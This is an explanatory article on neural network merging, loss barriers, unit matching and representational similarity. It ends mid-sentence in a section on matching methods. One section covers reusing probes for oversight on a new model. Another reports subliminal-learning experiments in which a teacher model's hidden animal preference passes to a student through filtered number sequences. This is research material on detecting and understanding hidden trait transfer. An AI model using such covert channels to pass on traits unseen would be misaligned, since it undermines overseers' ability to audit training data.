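# What neural network merging experiments reveal about convergent learned representations

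## What merging two networks means and what it could show

Merging two trained neural networks means combining their weights into one network of the same size, usually by averaging them. Ensembling, by contrast, runs both networks and combines their predictions. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that a merged network needs no more computing resources to run than either original. This is what attracts most practitioners to merging.

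Researchers also use merging to study what networks learn. Two networks that start from different random weights and share no earlier training often become equally good at a task, but averaging their weights usually produces a useless network. The two may have solved the task in different ways, or they may have solved it in the same way but stored the solution in a different order. Telling these explanations apart requires some vocabulary and a clear definition of "the same way."

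### Weights, units and training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and every unit does the same small calculation: it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer at once, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write

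z(ℓ+1) = σ(W(ℓ) z(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

where z(ℓ) is the list of numbers arriving at layer ℓ, W(ℓ) is the layer's table of weights, b(ℓ) holds the biases and σ is the nonlinear function.

The units between input and output are called hidden units, and the numbers they produce for a given input are their activations. The pattern of activations at a layer is the network's representation of that input. Running N inputs through a layer of D units produces a table with N rows and D columns. Each row holds the network's representation of one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use this table as the basis for comparing networks.

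Training starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's mistakes on a set of examples into a single number, where lower is better. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes a small batch of examples at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Two runs on the same data can therefore differ in their starting weights and in the order of their batches. Networks are independently trained if they have different random starting weights and no shared earlier training.

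### The loss barrier

Write θ for the full list of a network's weights. Two networks of the same shape have lists of the same length, so it is possible to mix them entry by entry: λθA + (1 − λ)θB, with λ somewhere between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is network A, at λ = 0 it is network B, and at λ = ½ it is the plain average. The mixtures form a straight line from one network to the other. The loss barrier, as Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it, is the largest rise in loss along that line above the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

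B(θA, θB) = max over λ of { L(λθA + (1 − λ)θB) − [λL(θA) + (1 − λ)L(θB)] }

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when this barrier is close to zero. A "mode" here is a solution that training reaches. The usual reference for the term is *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which studies whether training on different random batches leads to the same connected region.

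The formula varies slightly between papers. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, follow an older version that subtracts the plain average of the two end losses, whatever the value of λ. Suppose A has a loss of 0.1, B has a loss of 0.3, and the loss rises linearly from A to B. The weighted formula gives a barrier of zero, while the older one gives 0.1, because the loss reaches 0.3 at B and the plain average is 0.2. Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two end losses, which is more lenient. With the same ends, a loss of 0.3 at the midpoint would count as no barrier. The three versions agree when both networks have the same loss. Kiss and colleagues also describe an accuracy barrier, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of its ends.

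Entezari and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, an 18-layer design for classifying images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The barrier in training error was 0.897. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9, so the averaged network had lost almost everything that both originals had learned. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units trained on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the barrier was only 0.017.

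### One network in two orders

Two networks with two hidden units each are enough to show how averaging can go wrong even when the networks compute the same function. Network A computes relu(x1) − relu(x2). Network B is A with its two hidden units swapped, along with their connections.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x1) | relu(x2) | unit 1 − unit 2 |
| B | relu(x2) | relu(x1) | unit 2 − unit 1 |
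| Average of A and B | relu(½x1 + ½x2) | relu(½x1 + ½x2) | 0 × unit 1 + 0 × unit 2 |

On the input (3, 1), both A and B output 2. In the average, the outgoing weights +1 and −1 cancel, so the output is zero for every input. For positive inputs, the mixture at λ outputs (2λ − 1)² times A's output, so it falls smoothly to a quarter of A's output at λ = ¾ and to zero at λ = ½. If (3, 1) were the whole dataset, with 2 as the correct output, the squared error would be 0 at both ends, 2.25 at λ = ¾ and 4 in the middle. The loss barrier between A and B would then be 4, even though they differ only in the order of their units. Swapping B's units back before averaging makes the two lists of weights identical, so the average is A.

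Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match, because relu acts on each unit separately. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, replacing W(ℓ) with P W(ℓ), b(ℓ) with P b(ℓ) and W(ℓ+1) with W(ℓ+1) Pᵀ gives the same output for every input, since PᵀP is the identity. This is called permutation symmetry, which Ainsworth and colleagues credit to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's work of 1990. They count about 10^3498 possible orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They put the number of atoms in the observable universe at no more than about 10^82.

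Chance determines which of these orders a training run ends up with. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain that the usual random starting weights favour no ordering and that gradient training treats all the units of a layer alike, so nothing ties a particular role to, say, unit 17. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which two networks learned the same task, with an elliptical boundary between the classes, and both reached an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden unit in such a network defines a straight line across the plane. The lines of same-numbered units in the two networks differed in both position and direction.

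So a failed average of two raw networks is weak evidence that they differ inside. Unlike A and B, independently trained networks will not be exact reorderings of each other. The informative experiment is to search for the reordering that brings them closest (called matching) and then measure how much of the barrier remains.

Other changes besides reordering also leave a network's function intact. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it does not affect the output. Entezari and colleagues set this rescaling aside because, they argue, gradient descent tends to settle on balanced weights, whereas it reaches every ordering with equal probability. Some architectures also allow rotations. Bürgin and colleagues add a looser kind of symmetry, a change that would alter the function on some possible inputs but barely alters it on the data the network receives.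 For example, a unit with no input from a certain pixel may still be able to recover its brightness from neighbouring pixels. A barrier that remains after matching may therefore reflect an arbitrary difference that the matching did not cover.

### Four things two networks might share

"The same internal structure" can mean several things, and the experiments test different ones. The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

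| What the networks share | What this means | Experiments that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both give the same output for the same input | Comparing outputs |
| Information at a layer | The activations of either network suffice to work out the same facts | Stitching, in both directions |
| Geometry | A linear map or a rotation turns one network's activations into the other's | Similarity scores; moving probes and other tools |
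| Units | After reordering, each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other | Merging the weights after matching |

The last three claims concern a particular layer, and each stronger claim implies the weaker ones. If the units match, so does the geometry, and if the geometry matches, the layers carry the same information. Behaviour concerns the whole network, so a match at one layer does not guarantee it. For example, changing the outgoing weights of A's hidden layer from +1 and −1 to +1 and +1 leaves the hidden units identical but changes the function the network computes. Nor does a weaker kind of match guarantee the next stronger kind.

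Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may agree on a test's inputs only because those inputs are easy, and may disagree on unusual ones. Even networks that agree on every input can have different hidden representations. For example, network C could be A plus a third hidden unit that computes relu(−x1) and has an outgoing weight of zero. C and A then have the same output everywhere, but only C's hidden layer distinguishes x1 = −1 from x1 = −5, because relu turns both into zero in A.

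Stitching is the standard test for shared information. An experimenter feeds the early layers of one network into the late layers of another through a small trained connecting layer, and checks how well the hybrid does the task. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define two representations as equivalent for a task if, once you know either one, the other adds no information about the right answer. They prove that, with an ideal late half and no limit on the connecting layer, this equivalence holds exactly when stitching works perfectly in both directions. They show why one direction is not enough with the example of a single layer's input and output. The layer itself maps its input to its output, but stitching in reverse generally fails because the layer has discarded some information.

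Stitching has two limits. First, it tests only for information relevant to the task. A stitches perfectly into C because C's late half never uses the extra unit. Second, the result depends on the connecting layer. If two networks have the same outputs, both hidden layers must contain whatever determines those outputs, and a powerful enough connecting layer could always extract it. A successful stitch is therefore interesting when the connection is simple. Almudévar and Ortega make the general point that two representations that look different to a rigid observer may look identical to a more flexible one.

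Two layers can contain the same information but have different geometry. For example, one network might have a unit for "the animal is brown" and another for "the animal is large", while a second network has a unit for "brown" and one for "exactly one of brown and large". Both layers contain the same facts, because you can work out "large" from the second network's two units. But a linear map can't, because "large" is true when those units disagree and false when they agree, and no weighted sum with a cut-off separates those cases.

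Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden representation can vary in the simplest networks with a hidden layer, which have two layers and no nonlinear function, so that the output is W2W1x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 by QW1 and W2 by W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but stretches and skews the hidden activations. The hidden layer can also store features of the input that the task does not need. Together, these freedoms allow almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this by building a network that solves a classification task perfectly while its hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant.

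They also found solutions without this freedom. If the network has the smallest possible weights that solve the task, the training data determine its hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. Robustness to noise in the weights has a similar effect, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. The analysis covers every perfect solution, regardless of how training might reach it, so it doesn't show which kind ordinary training finds in a large nonlinear network. It does give a reason why separately trained networks could agree more than their task requires.

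Similarity scores compare geometry directly, but they disregard different kinds of differences, so saying that two networks are 90% similar means little unless the reader knows which score was used. Klabunde and colleagues arrange these differences in a hierarchy. Reorderings are a special case of rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles between inputs. Rotations and reflections are in turn a special case of invertible linear maps, which in general preserve neither. The orthogonal Procrustes score finds the rotation or reflection that brings one table of activations closest to the other and measures the remaining difference. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar it is in the other, and disregards rotation and overall scale. Canonical correlation analysis disregards every invertible linear map.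 When a layer has more units than there are test inputs, a score that disregards all such maps can rate all sufficiently varied representations as equivalent, an objection that Klabunde and colleagues trace to the work that introduced CKA.

Two networks can share geometry without sharing units. Suppose A's hidden activations are rotated by 45 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes roughly (1.41, 2.83). The distances between inputs stay the same, but each new unit mixes the two old ones, and no reordering can undo that. Merging weights is a more demanding test than comparing geometry, because averaging combines weights position by position in every layer at once. However, a low barrier alone does not establish that the networks share units. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks can merge without any reordering, which needs a separate explanation.

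### Why it matters for oversight

An oversight tool is anything that reads or changes a model's internal state so that people can check or correct it. The simplest is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether some property is present. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in activation space. Suppose a team has built a probe that flags false statements in one language model, and a new model then replaces it. The team would like to keep using the probe without collecting labelled examples again.

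Whether a probe built on one network can be used on another depends on which of the four kinds of agreement holds. Suppose a probe on network A reads the first unit, so it returns 3 on the input (3, 1). If it is attached unchanged to B, it returns 1, the value of the wrong variable, and nothing signals the error. If the team knows about the swap, it can move the probe to B's second unit and get 3 again. The same kind of repair works for a rotation or any other invertible linear map M from the old activations to the new ones, because a probe with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw on the new activations returns exactly the same values as a probe with weights w on the old ones. In the example of the brown and large animals, the second network still contains the information about "large", but no linear probe can recover it. A probe on C that distinguishes x1 = −1 from x1 = −5 has no counterpart in A because A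 lacks that information, even though the two networks behave identically on every input.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives related, general upper and lower bounds that connect the similarity of two networks' representations to how far an interpretation of one holds for the other. The bounds use linear similarity, which the paper acknowledges may poorly describe representations on curved surfaces.

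A probe also needs only one direction in the new model that corresponds to the direction it reads in the old one, even if the rest of the space differs. Two models might share that direction despite a mediocre overall similarity score, or fail to share it despite a high one. The overall score mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary a lot, and the property an overseer cares about may account for very little of that variation.

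## Networks that share a starting point, and when they stop merging

Unlike independently trained networks, networks that share some training can often be merged by averaging their weights without reordering units. A successful merge is therefore evidence of convergence only if the networks' similar structure did not come from shared training.

### Splitting a network partway through training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues measured how much common training this takes. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end, each with its own random example order and image alterations. They then tested 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two copies' final weights. They measured the barrier in error instead of loss, relative to the average error of the two trained copies, and treated anything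 under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

At k = 0 the copies share their random starting weights and nothing else. Only the copies of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, merged from there. For the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. This is a little surprising, because every unit begins with the same position and the same connections in both copies. Different batches of data were enough to pull them apart. With a later split, every network merged:

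| Network | Images | Earliest split after which the copies merge | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 needed a later split, and Inception-v3 did not get under the threshold at any split tested.

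Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the whole pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, restarting the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each weight change). The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the earlier runs, so they depend on the state of the network at the split rather than on how much training remains.

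The first 3% of training therefore determines something about ResNet-20 that the rest of training doesn't change. Because the experiment doesn't match units between the networks before merging them, it cannot show whether that is the solution itself or only which role each unit plays.

### Why averaging fine-tuned copies works

Fine-tuning amounts to a very late split. Developers pretrain one model on general data, then briefly train copies of it on a particular task. They usually keep the copy that scores best on held-out data, but *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of several copies often gives a better model.

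Write θ0 for the pretrained weights, and τ1 and τ2 for the changes that two fine-tuning runs make to them. The average of the two copies is

θ0 + ½(τ1 + τ2)

so the pretrained weights come through intact and only the changes get mixed. Song and Zheng add that fine-tuning keeps the hidden units in the roles they acquired in pretraining, which means that averaging position by position combines units that do related things. They also give a bound based on distance. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds K, then

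L(average) − ½[L(θ1) + L(θ2)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ1 − θ2‖²

Fine-tuned copies of a network tend to lie close together, and halving the distance between them cuts the largest possible rise in loss from merging to a quarter. This is only an upper limit, so networks that are far apart may still merge well.

Model soups don't depend on separate pretraining runs converging. They would work just as well if every run produced a completely different internal structure, because all the copies in a soup descend from a single run. Unit 17, for example, has a similar role in each copy because they all inherited it. Evidence of convergence has to come from networks with different random starting weights, whose units researchers generally have to match before merging. A probe that works on both a base model and its fine-tuned descendants is not by itself evidence of convergence, because those models also share a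 starting point.

### Text classifiers that learned different rules

Two models can fail to merge even when they share a whole pretraining run. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared many copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. The copies for a given task differed only in a random seed, which determined the order of the data and, in two of the tasks, the starting weights of a new final layer.

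Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A classifier that only checks for shared words will accept both. Juneja and colleagues tested for this shortcut with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that other researchers had designed to make it fail.

For each pair of models, the researchers measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. They then grouped the models by this gap, using only ordinary data from the task, and found two clusters, with low gaps inside each and higher gaps between them. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

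| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary test (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| Inference, same-words pairs from HANS (accuracy) | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions, scrambled wording (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, ordinary test (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 (one model) |
| Grammar, sentences from new sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) |

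The second row covers only pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, so a classifier that always answered yes would score 0. Even the larger cluster gets seven in ten wrong. The 12 models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on another part of HANS, where the second sentence is a complete grammatical phrase taken from the first. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster relies on a shortcut involving sentence structure, while the smaller one relies on another, treating a sentence as an unordered set of words. An ordinary test hardly distinguishes the two clusters.

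Differences in the order of units probably do not explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* to the units inside each of BERT's attention heads, the best match they found left every unit where it was, though they say a better reordering may exist. Longer training did not bring all the models together either. On the duplicate-question task, models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted towards the other cluster, but those near its centre moved further in.

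The new final layer may be part of the cause, because the copies did not inherit it. When Juneja and colleagues first trained that layer with the rest of BERT frozen, then fine-tuned the whole model, the barriers became much smaller and the clusters mostly disappeared. However, one of the 48 grammar models was still separated from the others, even though they differed only in the order of their data.

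The evidence that clusters correspond to rules is good for the inference task but weak elsewhere. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters' scores on scrambled questions differ by about one point, and ordinary test performance predicted the barriers better than performance on the scrambled questions did.

### Image classifiers that learned different cues

Juneja and colleagues had to work out afterwards which rules their models used, whereas Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built a rule into the images. They added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs. The box's position depended on the class, so a network could identify the class without recognising the object, and networks readily learn such cues. Changing the box and the photograph separately shows which one a network uses.

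Two networks count as mechanistically similar here if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. By this definition, a ResNet-18 trained on images with boxes and one trained on images without them are dissimilar. Lubana and colleagues found a loss barrier on the straight line between two such networks, and matching the units by their activations did not remove it. A curved path with an optimised intermediate point did connect them at low loss.

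They then took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without. At small and medium learning rates, a flat straight line usually still connected the fine-tuned network to the original, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box whenever one was present. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the reliance on the box disappeared. The same happened at small learning rates if the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training, because the network had learned nothing else it could use.

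Lubana and colleagues also tried to produce a barrier on purpose. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One raises the loss, up to a set limit, at random points on the line back to the original network. The other brings each class's average activations on images with the box closer to its average activations on images without it. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. In both cases, 60% of the original training images had boxes and the fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images.

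| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right place for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Right box, wrong photograph | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks perform about equally well on clean images. On the other test images, the ordinary network bases its predictions on the box, while the other does not use it and scores at about chance when only the box is informative. This large effect does not isolate the role of the barrier, because the second added term directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms mattered.

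### Does a barrier mean a different mechanism?

The abstract of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* states that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them. The body of the paper presents this as a conjecture, excludes differences that come from symmetries of the architecture, and proves it only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

The exception for symmetries matters because reordering a network's units can create a high barrier without changing its mechanism. Anyone applying the conjecture must first rule out such symmetries, and a failed search for a better match does not rule them out.

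Juneja and colleagues also found barriers between models with no visible division into rules. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers about as large as BERT's, yet they formed no clear clusters and did much better on the same-words pairs. Even for BERT, the loss barrier was a weaker guide to accuracy on these pairs than the convexity gap. Clusters based on the barrier had a correlation of −0.49 with accuracy, compared with −0.65 or stronger for the convexity gap.

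The conjecture is also hard to refute by experiment. Even if two networks had a barrier between them and responded identically to every input change the experimenter tested, a defender could reply that they would differ on some untested change.

A flat line does not imply a shared mechanism. Suppose that two input numbers, x1 and x2, are always equal in the training data, and that the correct output is their common value. One network outputs x1 and another outputs x2. Every mixture of the two is perfect on the training data, so there is no barrier, but the networks disagree if the inputs later differ. Lubana and colleagues mention linear models of this kind as an exception and regard such cases as mainly theoretical. They also argue, from their simplified setting, that a straight path can connect two different mechanisms only if they are similarly complex. Song and Zheng overstate the result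 when they summarise the paper as showing that a straight path with low loss implies similar mechanisms.

### What predicts whether fine-tuned models merge

Two studies look for predictors of successful merging among models with a common ancestor. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) worked with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters 1,931 multiple-choice questions, and it answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then repeatedly merged each successful adapter with random sets of others and recorded how often the correction survived.

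Corrections survived merging best when the original model had already given the right answer almost as much probability as its preferred wrong one. The size of the weight change hardly mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Similarly, among 81 adapters that each taught a Mistral model a whole task, more of the skill survived when the original model was already better at the task. But the adapters that merged worst had unusually large weights. In the question experiment, the most robust adapters kept their accuracy whichever adapters Rahamim and colleagues combined them with.

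These are correlations, but they fit the idea that merging preserves what the networks inherited from their shared starting model. A correction is diluted less by merging when it only slightly extends what the original model had already learned than when it requires learning something new.

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged all 2,415 possible pairs of 70 versions of CLIP, an image model, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings. In each layer, their merging rule averages the two models' changes from the pretrained weights and multiplies the result by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two changes. Changes in the same direction (c = 1) keep their full average, and unrelated changes (c = 0) leave only the pretrained weights. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the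 better of the two models they combined, both on ImageNet and on five collections of unusual images. Only pairs whose changes pointed in similar directions improved on both.

Beating the better parent is a harder test for a merged model than having no barrier. Even with no barrier between a good model and a poor one, their average will be worse than the good one. The detailed comparison of alignment also rests on only one random pair from each group. A second experiment supports the claim better. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started a soup from the best single model and chose the others to add by cosine similarity. It did about as well as a soup chosen by measuring accuracy.

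Alignment depends on both models in a pair, whereas Rahamim and colleagues found that an adapter's merging partners made little difference. This is probably because the CLIP models all learned the same task, in ways that could match or conflict, while each adapter stored an unrelated fact.

### Subliminal learning

Merging reveals inherited structure through the weights, and subliminal learning seems to reveal it through training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A language model instructed to love owls (the teacher) produced sequences of numbers. The experimenters filtered out anything related to owls and fine-tuned an unmodified copy of the same model (the student) on the rest. The student came to prefer owls.

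Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialised models. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if the two began with the same weights. A shared starting point therefore looked necessary.

Blank and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would explain this. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector because adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour. This vector makes the model favour cats and has arbitrary side effects on which numbers it produces. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same weights can fit the numbers better by learning the same direction, and it picks up the preference for cats as a result. In an unrelated model, the direction for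 cats has different side effects, so training on the numbers does not teach that direction. They supported this explanation by removing the vector from the teacher while it was generating numbers, after which almost no preference reached the student.

A June 2026 experiment tested whether animal preferences transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher of the same size named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. With numbers from an OLMo teacher, the rate was 1.2%. Preferences for dogs and tigers did not transfer from OLMo to Qwen either, and from Qwen to OLMo no animal gained more than 1.3 percentage points. Even within the Qwen family, when the student and teacher differed in size, the rates changed by only −3.7 to +0.7 points.

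Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if it depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. This suggests that arbitrary structure helps carry the preference, provided that both models share that structure. However, Hadley and Gultepe disagree with part of the steering-vector account, because they found the teacher's vector in students only when they had created the teacher's preference with a vector, not with an instruction.

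In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo then found transfer between models with no common origin. "The same starting point" can mean the same random weights before pretraining or the same finished model, and they separated the two. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families that shared their random starting weights, the order of their training data, both or neither. They had to train new models because published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights did not.

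| | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chat models with 7 billion parameters | Base models with 160 million to about 1 billion parameters |
| Source of the teacher's preference | An instruction | Fine-tuning |
| Measure | How often the student names the animal | Probability of the animal as the next word |
| Comparison | The student model before training | Students trained on numbers from an unbiased model |
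| Effect within one model | +65.7 points (cats, Qwen) | +35.3 points (Pythia), +9.6 (OLMo) |
| Effect between unrelated models | None | +2.5 points (Pythia and OLMo, both directions) |

The figures for Tang and colleagues are medians for only the students that outscored every comparison student. Among Pythia models, 97% of students met this standard when the teacher was the same model, and 19% did when the teacher had different starting weights and a different data order. When one model was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, 14% did. Few students would meet this standard by chance, so the transfer is real, but it is small and irregular. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

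The experiments' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for any students with an unusually strong preference, which is a good way to find a weak effect. Blank and colleagues compared their students with the untrained model, and some rates fell well below that baseline. Qwen's rate for dogs, for example, dropped from 10.1% to 5.2%. If training on numbers generally lowers such rates, a two-point gain could have gone unnoticed.

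Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's full table of next-word probabilities instead of from its numbers. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including between two generations of Qwen. But this table includes probabilities for the animals' names, even where no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely words and removed the names, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia to a larger one. Most of the transfer between these two models had been ordinary imitation of the teacher's outputs, which does not require any common internal structure.

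Subliminal learning thus doesn't require shared starting weights, but the number-based effect is many times stronger when the models descend from the same finished model. Sharing only the initial random weights helps much less. In Pythia, it raised the median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points when the data order differed. Among OLMo models trained on different text, it gave no advantage, with a median gain of 2.1 points against 2.5 for models that shared neither starting weights nor text. This agrees with the splitting experiments, in which identical random weights were rarely enough for two networks to merge.

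Only the small amount of transfer that remains between unrelated models could reflect convergence, and it is weak evidence. Two models trained on similar text could learn the same loose associations between numbers and animals without having similar units or geometry. The amount of transfer also depends heavily on which model is the teacher. When students learned from full probabilities, the smallest Pythia passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so the strength of transfer cannot directly measure it.

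## Image classifiers matched unit by unit

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independently trained networks fail to merge almost entirely because their units are in different orders. They proposed that if a network is wide enough, ordinary training almost always reaches solutions with no loss barriers between them once their hidden units are suitably reordered. The many separate low-loss regions of weight space would then be reordered copies of a single region. Most later work on matching units has tried to test or explain this idea.

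### The single-region conjecture

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes versions of the conjecture by what the reordering may depend on. In the weakest version, it may depend on both networks, so B can take one order to merge with A and another to merge with C. The informal statement is stronger because each network must have one order that works for all pairs at once. In the formal statement, A's new order may depend only on A, and the reordered A must connect to every other solution without that solution being reordered. Two solutions B and C would then both connect to the reordered A, so a path with a single bend would join them without reordering either. Most experiments test only the weakest version, on one pair at a time.

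Because there are too many orders to try them all, Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, a randomised search. It found orders that removed the barrier for some plain networks trained on MNIST digits, but none that helped the deeper VGG and ResNet designs. They therefore tested the conjecture indirectly, by shuffling the units of one trained network to make copies that satisfy it by construction. They then compared the barriers among these copies with those among independently trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers changed similarly as width and depth varied.

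Ainsworth and colleagues object that this result is also consistent with many separate low-loss regions. Networks that had learned unrelated solutions would have high barriers between them, just as shuffled copies of one network do. The objection seems right, particularly for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where averaging raises the error almost to the level of random guessing, as it would for any two incompatible networks.

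Entezari and colleagues proved that, for two networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights, reordering the hidden units of one can nearly remove the barrier between them if the layer is wide enough. The error bound shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the width and d the number of inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound would take a layer 2^1572 times as wide. The proof shows that a suitable order can exist, but it has no bearing on networks of realistic size.

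*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in networks without nonlinear functions, continuous paths connect all perfect solutions once units can be reordered. The invertible matrices that transform one solution into another have either positive or negative determinants, and no continuous path of invertible matrices links the two groups. Swapping two units changes the sign of the determinant, which moves the matrix into the other group. The paths between solutions may be curved, but merging by averaging requires a straight path.

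### Three ways to match units

In 2022, the three matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* made the conjecture much easier to test. Each keeps network A fixed and reorders B.

**Matching by activations.** Run the same training images through both networks and record what every unit does. Then, for each layer, choose the reordering P that minimises the total squared difference between A's activations and B's reordered ones:

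Σ ‖zA − P zB‖²

Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the products of paired units' activations. This is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and fast algorithms can solve it exactly. Each layer can be solved independently.

The best overall assignment may not give each unit its closest counterpart. Suppose the similarities between two pairs of units are as follows.

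| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A's unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Keeping the original order gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while swapping B's units gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The swap has the higher total, even though A's unit 1 resembles B's unit 1 more than it resembles its new partner.

**Matching by weights.** This method needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its full list of weights closest to A's, which means maximising

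Σ over layers ⟨WA(ℓ), P(ℓ) WB(ℓ) P(ℓ−1)ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. The difficulty is that each table of weights connects two layers. Reordering one layer rearranges its rows, and reordering the layer before rearranges its columns, so the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, which means that no efficient exact method is known.

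Their approximation improves one layer at a time. With all the other orders fixed, the best order for layer ℓ maximises

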